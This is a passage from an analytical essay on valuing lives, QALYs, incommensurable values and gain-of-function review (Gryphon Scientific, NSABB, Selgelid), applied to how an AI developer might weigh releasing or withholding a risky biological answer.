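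QALYs can also extend the VSL to injuries. The Department of Transportation uses them to value an injury as a fraction of the value of a death: 0.047 for a moderate injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. This matters for attacks that injure many more people than they kill. In the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, the 13 deaths would count as about $185 million at the current VSL. If 1,000 of the thousands injured had moderate injuries, those would add $667 million.

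### The medical value of one answer

An answer's expected medical benefit is the product of three numbers:

chance that the answer leads to a treatment × people treated × QALYs gained by each.

If the biologist's virus mostly disables people instead of killing them, the natural unit is the QALY. A vaccine that spared 60,000 people an illness, each with a loss of 0.5 QALYs, would save 30,000 QALYs. At the same 1 in 1,000 chance as before, the expected benefit of the answer would be 30 QALYs.

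The chance is the least reliable of the three numbers because it is the product of several estimates. Suppose the answer has a 1 in 10 chance of being right and useful, a company then has a 1 in 20 chance of developing a vaccine from it, and that vaccine has a 1 in 5 chance of passing its trials and reaching people. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000. If each of the three chances is halved, the answer is worth less than 4 QALYs, and if each is doubled, it is worth 240. The benefit could therefore be smaller or larger than an expected harm of 50 life-years, and refining the health weights would hardly help settle which.

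If the company would have found the same vaccine three years later without the system, only the illness prevented during those three years counts as a benefit of release.

The biologist's case also has a small mismatch of units. The harm from the outbreak is measured in life-years, but people do not live all their years in full health. By Kearsley's figures, an average American aged 40 has 40.7 years left, worth 33.6 QALYs, or about 0.83 QALYs a year. At that rate, the 50 life-years of expected harm are about 41 QALYs. The benefits, 30 QALYs from the vaccine and 10 life-years from early detection, total about 38. The system still withholds the answer, but the shortfall drops from 10 life-years to 3 QALYs.

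### Turning a life into a price per year

The HHS method for valuing a life-year divides the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the years a typical 40-year-old has left. Forty is the average age in the wage and survey studies behind the HHS estimate of the VSL. Dividing $14.1 million by 40.7 years gives about $346,000 per life-year.

Regulators usually discount the future, however, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a year of life 20 years from now counts as about 0.55 of a year today, and the 40.7 years shrink to 23.1. Dividing the same $14.1 million by fewer years gives each year a higher value.

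| Discount rate | Life-years left at 40 | Price per life-year | QALYs left at 40 | Price per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | about $346,000 | 33.6 | about $420,000 |
| 3% | 23.1 | $611,000 | 19.5 | $726,000 |
| 7% | 13.7 | $1,030,000 | 11.7 | $1,205,000 |

The conversion between lives and life-years is exact only for a person of 40. At the transport department's value of a statistical life, an outbreak that killed 1,000 people with 10 years left each would count as $14.2 billion, and one that killed 300 children with 70 years left each would count as $4.3 billion. Measured in life-years, the second outbreak is worse, with 21,000 lost against 10,000 in the first. A developer has to decide whether it wants to prevent deaths or lost years of life before it can use either figure.

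### Why the health service pays so much less

At an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, NICE's range is $32,500 to $45,500 per QALY. The undiscounted American price of a life-year is 8 to 11 times as high. The American price of a QALY at a 3% discount rate is 16 to 22 times as high, and this is the fairer comparison because NICE also discounts.

Part of this gap comes from comparing two countries and two sets of studies, but a large gap remains within Britain. The Green Book's figure, based on willingness to pay, was £70,000 per QALY in 2020/21 prices. The health department used it to value the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million. At £30,000 per QALY, the same benefits would have been worth about £179 million.

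Willingness to pay measures how much of their own spending people would give up for better health, while NICE is supposed to work out what the health service loses when it pays for something new. The NHS has a fixed budget, so every drug it adds takes money from other care. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) explains that this *opportunity cost* depends on how much health the displaced care would have produced, and cites estimates that the NHS produces a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, a drug approved at £30,000 per QALY displaces about 2.3 QALYs of other care for each one it provides.

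That estimate has critics too. Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use £15,000, £30,000 or a £70,000 per QALY* (2024) quotes Sampson and Cookson, who think the marginal cost of a QALY is an insufficient basis for decisions about future treatments. NICE's own range originally came from the judgement of the people who set it up, not from data on displaced care.

If people would pay £70,000 for a QALY that the NHS can produce for £13,000, the NHS budget seems too small. NICE holds that the government should set the level of health spending, while NICE's committees judge what to buy within it. Using a low price per QALY to allocate a fixed budget is therefore compatible with people being willing to pay much more.

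*Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes making the willingness-to-pay figures consistent by deriving the VSL, the value of a life-year and the value of a QALY from the same people's preferences about gains in life expectancy. That would remove discrepancies between studies but not the gap with NICE's range, because the opportunity cost would still depend on the budget.

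### Which price fits an AI answer

Withholding an answer doesn't free up any hospital money, so a developer has no fixed health budget to protect. Willingness to pay seems the better guide for pricing deaths and illness. When benefit and harm are both already in QALYs, the developer doesn't need a price.

Using a different price for a life-year on each side would be the worst mistake. Suppose a developer took its price for benefits from a British drug appraisal and its price for harms from an American regulation. It would value the biologist's 40 life-years of benefit at about $39,000 each, or $1.6 million, and the 50 life-years of harm at $611,000 each, or $30.6 million. The harm would look about 20 times as large as the benefit, though it is only a quarter larger in life-years.

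The health service's cost per QALY matters when an answer changes what hospitals spend. The biologist's answer might save hospitals $3 million. If that money goes back to taxpayers or patients, it is worth about 5 life-years at $611,000 each, far below the 50 life-years of expected harm. If the hospitals have a fixed budget and produce a QALY for £13,000 (about $16,900), the saving would produce about 178 QALYs, enough on its own to justify releasing the answer. The £13,000 estimate is for the NHS, and a system without a fixed budget might turn much less of the saving into health.

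A new treatment's cost, by contrast, reduces its net benefit. Suppose the answer led to a drug that gave 60,000 patients 0.5 QALYs each, at £5,000 a patient. In the NHS, spending that £5,000 would displace other care worth about 0.38 QALYs, leaving a net gain of about 0.12 per patient. The same 1 in 1,000 chance would then be worth about 7 QALYs instead of 30. A developer that counted only the health of the people who take the drug would overstate the benefit about fourfold.

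### Rich countries and poor ones

Richer people can afford to pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. The US transport department applies one value to everyone in the country, whatever their age or income. Differences in income become a problem again when harm crosses a border, as it would in an outbreak.

In a country where real incomes are a tenth of American ones, the VSL is $1.42 million with an income elasticity of 1.0, about $4 million with the older elasticity of 0.55, and about $0.5 million with 1.44, one of the newer estimates. An outbreak that kills 1,000 people there would count as $0.5 billion to $4 billion of harm, compared with $14.2 billion in the United States. A withholding rule that used national values would therefore accept several times as much risk to people in poor countries as to people in rich ones.

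Economists have a serious reason for using a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) in poor countries. A government there that spent up to $14.2 million per life on road safety would be taking money from food, schools and clinics that its citizens value more. Using a local VSL avoids this. But the argument holds only when the people who pay for the safety also receive it. If a developer in California answers a vaccine company in Germany, and the answer could contribute to an outbreak in Bangladesh, people in Bangladesh bear the extra risk without saving any money.

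One reply is to use a single value of a statistical life (VSL) worldwide, as the transport department does within one country. Another is to show who bears the harm as well as the total. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) say in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that analysts must do this because VSL estimates depend on income, and acknowledge that their interim figures rely on extrapolation.

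If a life is valued at $14.2 million everywhere, an answer that saved poor farmers $10 million worth of crops but caused one expected death among them would count as a net harm, even though the farmers might prefer the crops. Counting deaths and illness in life-years or QALYs avoids part of this problem, because neither unit depends on income, but adding the crops to the same total still requires a price.

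### Disabled people and the QALY

A drug that adds ten years to the life of someone in full health produces 10 QALYs. For someone whose disability gives them a quality weight of 0.6, the same ten years produce 6. At a fixed price per QALY, the health service would pay 40% less to keep the disabled person alive. The Regulatory Policy Committee lists this among the main objections to QALYs, along with the objection that they can miss gains in dignity and independence.

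The objection is stronger because the weights come from a sample of the public, most of whom are imagining the condition, and a person who has lived with it for years may find it much less bad than they expect. Defenders reply that the public's view is the right one to use because taxpayers fund the health service. This is a reasonable argument about who should set priorities for public money, but a weaker answer to a disabled patient who disagrees with the weight.

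The same problem arises when a withholding rule measures harm in QALYs. An outbreak in a care home then counts for less than an equally deadly one in an office, because the residents have fewer years left and each of those years has a lower weight. Such a rule would allow more risk to people who are already ill.

In reply, some health economists offer equal-value life-year measures. These count each added year of life the same for everyone and use quality weights only for improvements during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The drug above would then score the same for both patients. But these measures give no credit for better health during the added years, so two drugs that each add five years would score the same even if one left patients in constant pain and the other did not.

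HHS already prices a year of life at $611,000 whatever the person's health. The US transport department makes no adjustment for disabled passengers when it values preventing deaths, though it tells analysts to inform decision-makers when a measure particularly affects them. A developer could likewise count the years lost to an outbreak equally and keep QALY weights for illness. Its units for death and illness would then no longer match exactly, and a treatment that trades a shorter life for a healthier one could score differently depending on the convention used.

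## The view that some values have no common measure

A price per life-year lets a developer compare the biologist's vaccine with the outbreak her answer might help to cause, but it does not cover what virologists would learn about immunity. The first tally counted that knowledge as zero, and her answer fell 10 life-years short. Some philosophers think no number of life-years would be the right value for that knowledge. If they are correct, better data and larger surveys will never supply one. But "no common measure" can mean several things, and some of them are much less damaging to a withholding rule than others.

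### No unit, no ranking, or neither better

The mildest version of this view is that two values share no unit. The ancient Greeks found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, but the diagonal is still longer. Ruth Chang makes the same point about goods in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Perhaps no unit measures both the value of buying a new car and the value of giving the money to Oxfam, but giving it away may still be morally better. Values that are incommensurable in this sense can often be ranked. For example, a general theory of immunity clearly matters more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single death, even without a unit that measures both.

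A stronger claim is that two options are *incomparable*, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang argues that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. Apples, for example, are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy. A withholding rule therefore has to name the respect in which it compares a discovery with a death, perhaps "the public good". Options that lack a shared unit may still be comparable, although incomparable options always lack one. Joseph Raz, who started much of the modern debate, used "incommensurable" for what Chang calls "incomparable", and the two claims have been easy to confuse since.

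Chang defends a third possibility, *parity*. Two options are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Someone who says that life is priceless may instead mean that any amount of life outranks any amount of anything else, which the philosopher James Griffin called trumping. Trumping is a complete ranking, with an infinite exchange rate between life and everything else. A system that followed it would withhold every answer that raised anyone's chance of death by any amount, including most answers about chemistry and many about cooking.

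### The small-improvement argument

Raz's best-known example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, quote the test he proposed in 1986, under which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not the other.

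To apply this test to the biologist's answer, suppose that a panel of reviewers knows all the relevant facts. Release would give virologists the discovery about immunity and cause an expected loss of 10 life-years, after subtracting the countable benefits. Withholding would bring neither the discovery nor the loss.

1. The reviewers judge that release is not better than withholding, and that withholding is not better than release.
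2. The system could leave out a detail that virologists don't need, which would lower the expected loss to 9 life-years. This trimmed answer is better than the original, because it gives the same discovery at less risk.
3. The reviewers are still torn. They do not judge the trimmed answer better than withholding.
4. If the original answer and withholding were equally good, anything better than the original would also be better than withholding. The trimmed answer is better than the original and not better than withholding, so the two were never equally good.

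On this view, release may be neither better than withholding, nor worse, nor equal to it. Amounts of money can always be compared in one of these ways. A person who can't choose between two envelopes because each contains $100 will choose at once if someone adds a dollar to one.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Donald Regan, who holds that of any two well-described things one is better or they are exactly equal, would say that the reviewers have made a mistake. A more common objection is that the reviewers are simply unsure. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) sets out and defends Chang's reply to that objection, which uses a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has tasted both knows everything there is to know about how they taste to her. She may still be torn, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not settle the choice.

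That reply is less convincing for discoveries. Tasters are the authority on their own pleasure, but no reviewer can be sure what a finding about immunity will lead to in 20 years. Much of a real panel's hesitation would come from this ignorance, and the argument shows only that some hesitation could remain without it.

### Parity, or a failure to compare

Chang does not conclude from the argument that the options are incomparable. She imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, he finds that neither tastes better and declares that they can't be compared, because he has overlooked the relation "equally good". Chang thinks people who recognise only these three relations may have overlooked a fourth, parity, in the same way.

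Chang argues that such options are comparable. The argument can start with a very minor finding, such as a slightly more exact figure for the virus's diameter. Ten life-years clearly outweigh it, so the two are comparable. The finding can then become more important in small steps until it is the discovery about immunity. Chang holds that a small change along one dimension can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the discovery must also be comparable with the 10 life-years. Critics, including Luke Elson, have questioned this step. It looks like the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all of them does.

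Martijn Boot thinks that comparison does fail in the hard cases, but in *Problems of Incommensurability* he limits where this can happen. The two values must lack a common unit, neither can be definitely more important than the other, and the amounts at stake must be significant on both sides. A large risk of an outbreak weighed against a trivial finding does not meet the last condition, so that case is easy to judge.

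Boot's main example comes from medicine and shows that a shared unit does not always help. A health service can afford to treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients have a serious form of a disease and would gain one QALY each from treatment. The others have a milder form and would gain two. Treating the milder cases produces 1,000 QALYs instead of 500, but it passes over the people in greater need. Treating the milder cases is better when measured in QALYs, but it is still unclear whether benefit or need should count for more.

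### Broome's alternative

The philosopher John Broome thinks that all these cases are vague. His chapter in the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited begins by comparing a reddish orange with a row of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end are definitely not. In between, the word "redder" is too imprecise to give an answer. One could make it precise by drawing the line at any of several places, and Broome counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true wherever the line goes.

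The value of the discovery might be vague in the same way. Suppose that reasonable people could put it anywhere between 4 and 25 life-years and that nothing settles which figure is right. At 4, withholding is better than losing 10 life-years, and at 25 release is better. On each figure, release is better than withholding, worse than it or equally good, but none of these relations holds on every figure. The small-improvement argument then loses its force, because reducing the loss to 9 life-years doesn't make release definitely better when some of the figures are below 9.

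Broome once supported this view with his collapsing principle. Suppose that X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X. According to the principle, this slight advantage makes Y definitely better. He now accepts that the principle has exceptions. Chang objects more basically to his comparison of the case to scales that tip at the slightest difference in weight. She replies that the comparison works only for things that can be measured in units, and whether values can be measured that way is the point in dispute.

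She also argues that vagueness doesn't explain what makes hard choices hard. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, people can settle the matter by agreeing on how to use the word. If the reviewers agree to value the discovery at 12 life-years, they may be entitled to make that their rule, but whether the discovery is worth the risk still seems an open question.

This is a good objection to the idea that the trouble lies only in the word "better". It matters less for the design of a withholding rule, because Chang and Broome agree that a slight change in risk may not settle the question and that a large enough change will. Their disagreement has practical consequences mainly when the same kind of tie recurs.

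### The case against pricing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different argument against a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains that, on her account, calling something good means roughly that it makes sense to value it. She holds that if comparing the overall worth of two goods has no practical point, there is no truth about which is worth more. If a woman could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, Anderson thinks she would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and would have no use for a figure for each relationship.

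A developer could reason in the same way. It might owe some protection against deliberate attack to the people an outbreak would kill, however interesting the discovery was. The developer would still have to say what it owes to whom. Its obligations can also conflict, since it may owe something to patients who are waiting for the vaccine. Chang replies to Anderson that some situations do call for a comparison. A system that must either answer or decline is in such a situation every time it receives a request.

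Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on some things is part of having them. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. On his view, someone who names a figure is incapable of that kind of companionship, though they haven't made an arithmetical error. In experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, people tended to choose things like friendship over money and goods, and they found choices between such things and money the easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were following a rule instead of calculating. This supports Raz's description of how people think, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

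On this view, pricing dangerous research looks worse. Under a levy, a company could pay $1.4 million and impose a tenth of an expected death on strangers who had not agreed to the risk. Critics would still object if the sum were ten times larger.

In law, Cass Sunstein argued in 1994 that forcing some goods onto a single metric distorts people's considered judgements about what kind of goods those are. He did not want officials to stop counting costs and benefits, and he later ran the White House office that reviews them for federal regulations. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling went further in the early 2000s. They argued that dollar values for lives are implausible and that adding everything up hides who gets hurt. They also objected to discounting, which at 3% a year counts 100 deaths a century from now as about 5. And they thought the method less open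 than it looks, because the important judgements are hidden in technical choices. The US transport department's decision to leave two studies with high estimates out of its VSL is a fair example.

With Rachel Massey, they also examined past decisions, including the removal of lead from petrol, and concluded that a cost-benefit analysis using the information available at the time would probably have opposed the early limits. This is a serious objection, but more to incomplete analysis than to a common unit. By 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency had put figures on more of the harm from lead, and its own cost-benefit analysis strongly favoured removing nearly all of it.

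Matthew Adler, a law professor, gives the most useful reply to the critics. With Eric Posner, he defends cost-benefit analysis as a procedure for officials, chosen because it tracks people's overall welfare better than the alternatives do. An official may still reject a policy because it is unfair, since Adler doesn't treat the total as the definition of the right decision. Chang is more critical of the method, but she leaves room for this defence by allowing that it might serve as a crude heuristic.

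If Adler is right, a withholding rule that uses an exchange rate should be judged by whether reviewers with a rough figure make fewer bad decisions than reviewers without one, even if no true rate exists. But this defence works only where there is a fact about which option leaves people better off. In a genuine tie there may be no such fact, and a precise total would then give reviewers unfounded confidence in one option.

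### Does every decision reveal a price?

Economists reply that choices reveal a common measure. Suppose a developer releases an answer like the biologist's with an expected harm of 8 life-years and withholds a similar one with an expected harm of 12. Its choices imply that it values such a discovery at between 8 and 12 life-years, even if it denies that the two can be compared. The earlier calculation, which priced an answer at about $1.4 million under a harm-only threshold, used much the same reasoning.

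Inferring an exchange rate between two values from a person's choice works only if the person ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal. Goodman points out that someone who picks apple pie over lemon sorbet may think the two are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. Her choice then doesn't show that she values the pie at least as highly, so using it to prove an exchange rate is circular.

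Implied prices also vary in ways that no true rate could. Under the harm-only threshold, the implied price rose with the baseline probability of the disaster, though nobody believes that a discovery becomes more valuable when a disaster becomes more likely. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whom Goodman cites, found a similar inconsistency in people, who can rank two things one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. This suggests that people often work out a preference only when asked for one.

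Still, the rejoinder weakens this view somewhat. Every developer would release a major discovery if it meant losing one thousandth of a life-year, and none would release a piece of trivia if it meant losing 10,000 lives, so knowledge and lives can be compared in at least some cases. Implied prices can also help identify bad decisions, such as releasing a minor finding while withholding a major one that carries less risk. Reversing both decisions is an improvement at any exchange rate, so even people who deny that a true rate exists should want to know about such mistakes.

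### Deciding without a single rate

A rule can use a range of rates where nobody can defend one. Let M be the benefits that reviewers can count in life-years, H the expected harm, and k the number of life-years that the discovery is worth. Suppose that the admissible values of k, the ones a reasonable person could hold, run from a low of k₁ to a high of k₂. The rule is then:

- release if M + k₁ > H;
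- withhold if M + k₂ < H;
- otherwise apply a default.

With M at 40 and k between 4 and 25, the system releases the biologist's answer if its expected harm is below 44 life-years and withholds it if the harm is above 65. Her answer has an expected harm of 50, so the default applies. A panel that could narrow the range for k to between 12 and 25 would release the answer without agreeing on an exact value.

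The HHS range for the VSL, $6.6 million to $21.5 million, works the same way. An answer that saves $5 million of property is worth releasing at every value in that range if it causes fewer than about 0.23 expected deaths, and at none of them if it causes more than about 0.76. But the same value has to be used for lives saved and lives lost. Suppose an answer prevents 0.5 deaths and causes 0.4. A cautious analyst who used the low value for the lives saved and the high one for the lives lost would compare $3.3 million of benefit with $8.6 million of harm and withhold the answer, even though its benefit exceeds its harm whenever both are measured at the same value.

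Somebody must also decide which rates are admissible. If the panel includes one person who gives knowledge no weight and another who would accept almost any loss for it, the default will decide nearly every disputed case. Richard Pildes and Anderson argue that people need to take part in democratic institutions before they can form a rational ordering for collective choices. A withholding rule would therefore need a public process for setting the range, which no formula can replace.

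Sometimes a third option makes it unnecessary to agree on the exchange rate. Suppose the whole discovery is worth k life-years. A full answer gives all of it at a net loss of 10 life-years, and a partial answer gives nine tenths of it at a net loss of 1. The full answer is then worth k − 10, the partial answer 0.9k − 1, and withholding 0. The partial answer is the best of the three whenever k is between about 1.1 and 90, so reviewers whose estimates of k range from 4 to 25 could all vote for it.

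Some theories of choice would rule out a partial answer. Isaac Levi proposed that an option is acceptable only if it is best by at least one relevant consideration. The full answer is best for knowledge and withholding is best for safety, but the partial answer comes second on both, so his test excludes it if those are the only two considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this result when the middle option is only slightly worse on each count, and the partial answer gives good reason to share that doubt. The test gives a more sensible result if each admissible exchange rate between knowledge and safety counts as a separate consideration.

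A developer that withholds whenever the rates disagree will reach the same verdicts as one that believes the discovery is worth exactly 4 life-years, the bottom of the range, and one that always releases in such cases will act as if it were worth 25. An observer would infer an exchange rate that the developer doesn't believe in. It is still better to state the range and the default separately, because reviewers then know which verdicts rest on shared judgements and which on the default, and the developer can change the default without pretending to have learned something about the value of knowledge.

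Whether a default is justified depends on the theory of choice. Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that is merely not worse than any other. By the second standard, either verdict is acceptable when neither is better, even if the two are incomparable. Chang disagrees. She thinks that if no comparison holds at all, reasons can't settle the choice, and the chooser can only "plump" for one option without having sufficient reason for it.

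### How ties can add up badly

Suppose that the default leaves tied cases to the reviewer on duty. On Monday the biologist's answer can be released to vetted researchers only, with a net loss of 9 life-years. The rates conflict, and Monday's reviewer withholds the answer. By Tuesday the vetting programme has closed, and the answer can only be released to everyone, with a loss of 11. The rates conflict again, and Tuesday's reviewer releases it. Neither reviewer broke the rule, but the developer has accepted a loss of 11 life-years for a discovery it could have had for a loss of 9.

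Broome argues for vagueness using a case with this structure, in which a student chooses between his mother and the Free French. If the discovery is worth more than 9 life-years, Monday's refusal was wrong. If it is worth less than 11, Tuesday's release was wrong. At least one of these is true whatever the discovery is worth, so someone definitely made a mistake, even if nobody can say who. On the view that the options are on a par or incomparable, both decisions were permissible and nobody is at fault for the bad result. Broome thinks this counts against that view.

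One reply from defenders of parity is that people who keep switching between careers fail at both, so the value of a career gives them a reason to stick with one. This applies less well to a developer, whose decisions about separate questions don't need to form a career. Chang's own reply is that someone facing a tie can *commit* to one side, and that the commitment creates a new reason to stay on it. If Monday's reviewer had committed the developer to safety in cases of this kind, Tuesday's would have had a reason to refuse. Broome accepts that people can do this, but notes that they often drift into a choice without committing to anything.

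A fixed default prevents the Monday and Tuesday problem, because a developer that always withholds in ties would have refused both times. A default of keeping current practice does not prevent it. A developer that changes its practice only when the change is better at every admissible rate may keep answering an old question that loses 20 life-years while refusing a new one of equal scientific value that would lose 6. Answering the new question instead of the old one would save 14 life-years with no loss of knowledge, but a reviewer who looks at one question at a time will never see this.

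Errors from a fixed default accumulate, because every tie goes the same way. Suppose the system withholds 1,000 tied answers, each of which would have produced one discovery and a loss of 10 life-years. The refusals save a net 6,000 life-years if each discovery is valued at 4 life-years, and lose a net 15,000 if each is valued at 25. Reviewing tied cases in batches would help. Among discoveries of similar importance, any rate that favours releasing an answer at a loss of 11 life-years also favours releasing one at a loss of 9, so a panel can at least release the safer ones first.

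### Can a machine break a tie?

Goodman argues that choices between options on a par can't and shouldn't be delegated to AI. Machine learning systems train towards an objective that reduces good and bad results to a single number. One number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, but options on a par have none of these relations. His example is hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of a fair algorithm, and several of the most attractive can't all be satisfied at once except in special cases. Goodman thinks that some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one, as Chang describes, and he believes that only people can do that.

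Goodman's argument is stronger on who should make the commitment than on what software can represent. The rule with a range of rates uses ordinary arithmetic, and a program can report that the rates give different results without picking one. So a system could recognise some ties and leave its developer to resolve them. His point still applies to the default, which somebody has to choose and take responsibility for.

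Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree that robots can't bind themselves as people do by making promises. But they doubt that designers can make every commitment in advance. Suppose that designers program a robot always to prefer P to R when the two are on a par. Sooner or later it meets a slightly improved R, and the commitment doesn't settle whether the improvement is enough to change the choice. A developer that decided to withhold the biologist's answer would face the same difficulty when a somewhat safer version came along.

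They add that parity does not carry over from one pair to the next. The original and trimmed answers may both be on a par with withholding, although the trimmed one is better than the original. A system can't learn this from a single score for each answer, so its training data would have to describe pairs of options. Broome's vagueness account avoids this problem because each admissible rate produces an ordinary ranking. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest more simply that the robot could treat all tied options as good enough and pick one, or stop and phone a person. Picking at random would be a poor policy for dangerous answers, since it would reproduce the Monday and Tuesday problem by design. Asking a person is safer, but reviewers can handle only a limited number of calls.

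There is not yet a standard way to measure how well AI systems weigh incommensurable values. *An incommensurability benchmark?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes developing one. It starts from Anthropic's remark that people still have an advantage in research judgement, including "choosing which problems matter", which the writer thinks may require weighing such values. The writer asks readers what a good benchmark would look like. In an earlier article in the journal *AI & Society*, the writer suggested a kind of Turing test for incommensurability.

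A benchmark needs an answer key, which a true tie doesn't have, but some failures could still be scored. A tester could check whether a model calls two options equal and then remains undecided after one of them improves, which is inconsistent. The tester could also offer the Monday and Tuesday choices in separate conversations and count how often the model gives up 11 life-years for something it had refused to give up 9 for.

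## The view that benefits and harms should be rated separately

The last of the competing views is that experts should rate benefit and harm separately and leave the balance to judgement. Reviewers who can't agree how many life-years a discovery is worth may still agree that it is important and that the research behind it carries moderate risk. The US government tried this approach when deciding whether to fund gain-of-function experiments.

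### How Gryphon Scientific assessed the research

The pause on new funding began in October 2014 and covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory route. The government asked a federal advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), how to evaluate such proposals. In May 2015 the board unanimously approved a framework to guide Gryphon Scientific's study (NSABB, 2015).

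Rocco Casagrande led the study and, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015), divided it into accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, because each needed different evidence. A second presentation with the same title (Casagrande, 2016) gave the results. Gryphon measured a change in every part, comparing the risks with those of the same work on natural strains, and the benefits with what other kinds of research could deliver.

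For accidents, which had the most data, Gryphon multiplied together the chance that someone outside containment becomes infected, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences of a global outbreak. It found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. A flu strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose more pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits posed less risk than the 1918 virus. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to calculate absolute risks, so even for accidents Gryphon gave only relative risks.

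Nobody could say how often theft or sabotage would happen, so Gryphon calculated the break-even rate at which they would be as dangerous as accidents. Suppose that accidents start one outbreak every 200 years, and that a thief who secretly infects a member of the public starts an outbreak half the time. Theft would then match accidents if it happened once every 100 years. Gryphon's own break-even range was once every 50 to 200 years. Given how often such events had occurred, it concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

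It assessed qualitatively the risk that published findings would be misused, which is the risk closest to that of an AI answer. It counted a remaining risk only if a finding would help an attacker and nobody had already published the method. Little risk remained for influenza, because the methods were already in print. The remaining risk for coronaviruses was significant, although scientists lacked the laboratory models needed for the work.

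Gryphon did not quantify the benefits, partly because they lay in the future. Instead, its staff collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed researchers. Gryphon called experiments that raise the yield of flu viruses "uniquely critical" for producing enough vaccine. Experiments that make animal flu viruses more transmissible could help officials choose which vaccines to prepare, but other data contributed more to that choice.

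Some questions can be answered from these findings without putting benefits and harms on a common scale. For bird flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that raised the accident risk, and other methods could supply part of its benefit. But a risk of "once every 50 to 200 years" can't be subtracted from a benefit described as "uniquely critical", so somebody had to decide whether the benefit was enough.

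### How the advisory board combined the parts

The early May 2016 draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, by NSABB's working group, proposed two stages instead of adding benefits and harms together. The first stage covered only danger. A proposal needed extra review if it could produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible (and so likely to spread uncontrollably among people) and highly virulent. The working group thought only a small subset of the research would qualify.

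Reviewers from several disciplines would consider benefit at the second stage, when they compared each proposal with a set of principles. The government would fund only research consistent with those principles. Scientific merit was central, but legal, ethical, public health and social considerations also counted. The draft concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits do not justify the risks, but it gave no formula for identifying them.

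According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the full board met on 24 May to discuss and finalise the recommendations. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and issued guidance on funding decisions.

A two-stage procedure like this saves effort, since most research never reaches the panel. But the first stage treats a modest benefit and an enormous one the same. That does little damage if flagged research is only sent for review. An AI system that refused everything the first stage flagged would be deciding on harm alone.

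### Why a complete set of numbers might not settle it

The National Institutes of Health also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, he doubted that any risk-benefit assessment could decide the matter, because the actions of malicious people are hard to predict and the study would leave some benefits unquantified. He argued that even with reliable figures for everything, people would still have to decide how much each kind of good matters. For example, no experiment can show whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake or only for the cures it brings.

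Attitudes to risk can matter as much. Suppose a study would certainly save 100 lives but had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is also 100, so expected values give no reason to prefer running the study or refusing it. Many people would refuse, and Selgelid thinks it is not obviously irrational to give losses more weight than equal gains.

He proposed using eight considerations to place each study on a spectrum from most to least acceptable, rather than setting a cutoff. They are the importance of the question, whether benefits can be expected to outweigh risks, how far researchers have minimised the risks, how manageable the remaining risks are, how fairly the risks and benefits are distributed, whether the decision reflects the public's values, the quality of the evidence, and how far other countries accept the work.

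A study that does better than another on all eight counts ranks as more acceptable on the spectrum, whatever weights are used. In most pairs, each study will do better on some counts, so their order depends on the weights, which Selgelid wants the public to supply. He argues that experts have no special authority to choose them. He doesn't reject common units, and suggests lives saved as a workable stand-in for human well-being.

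Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who had both served on the advisory board for nine years, propose in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that the importance of the scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable. They note that the calculations in the debate were hardly more settled than the verbal arguments. Some suggested a serious accident was likely in the near future, and others put the probability near zero. This disagreement suggests that numbers may not end the argument, but it doesn't show that the benefits were any easier to judge.

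### A simple grade for public health benefit

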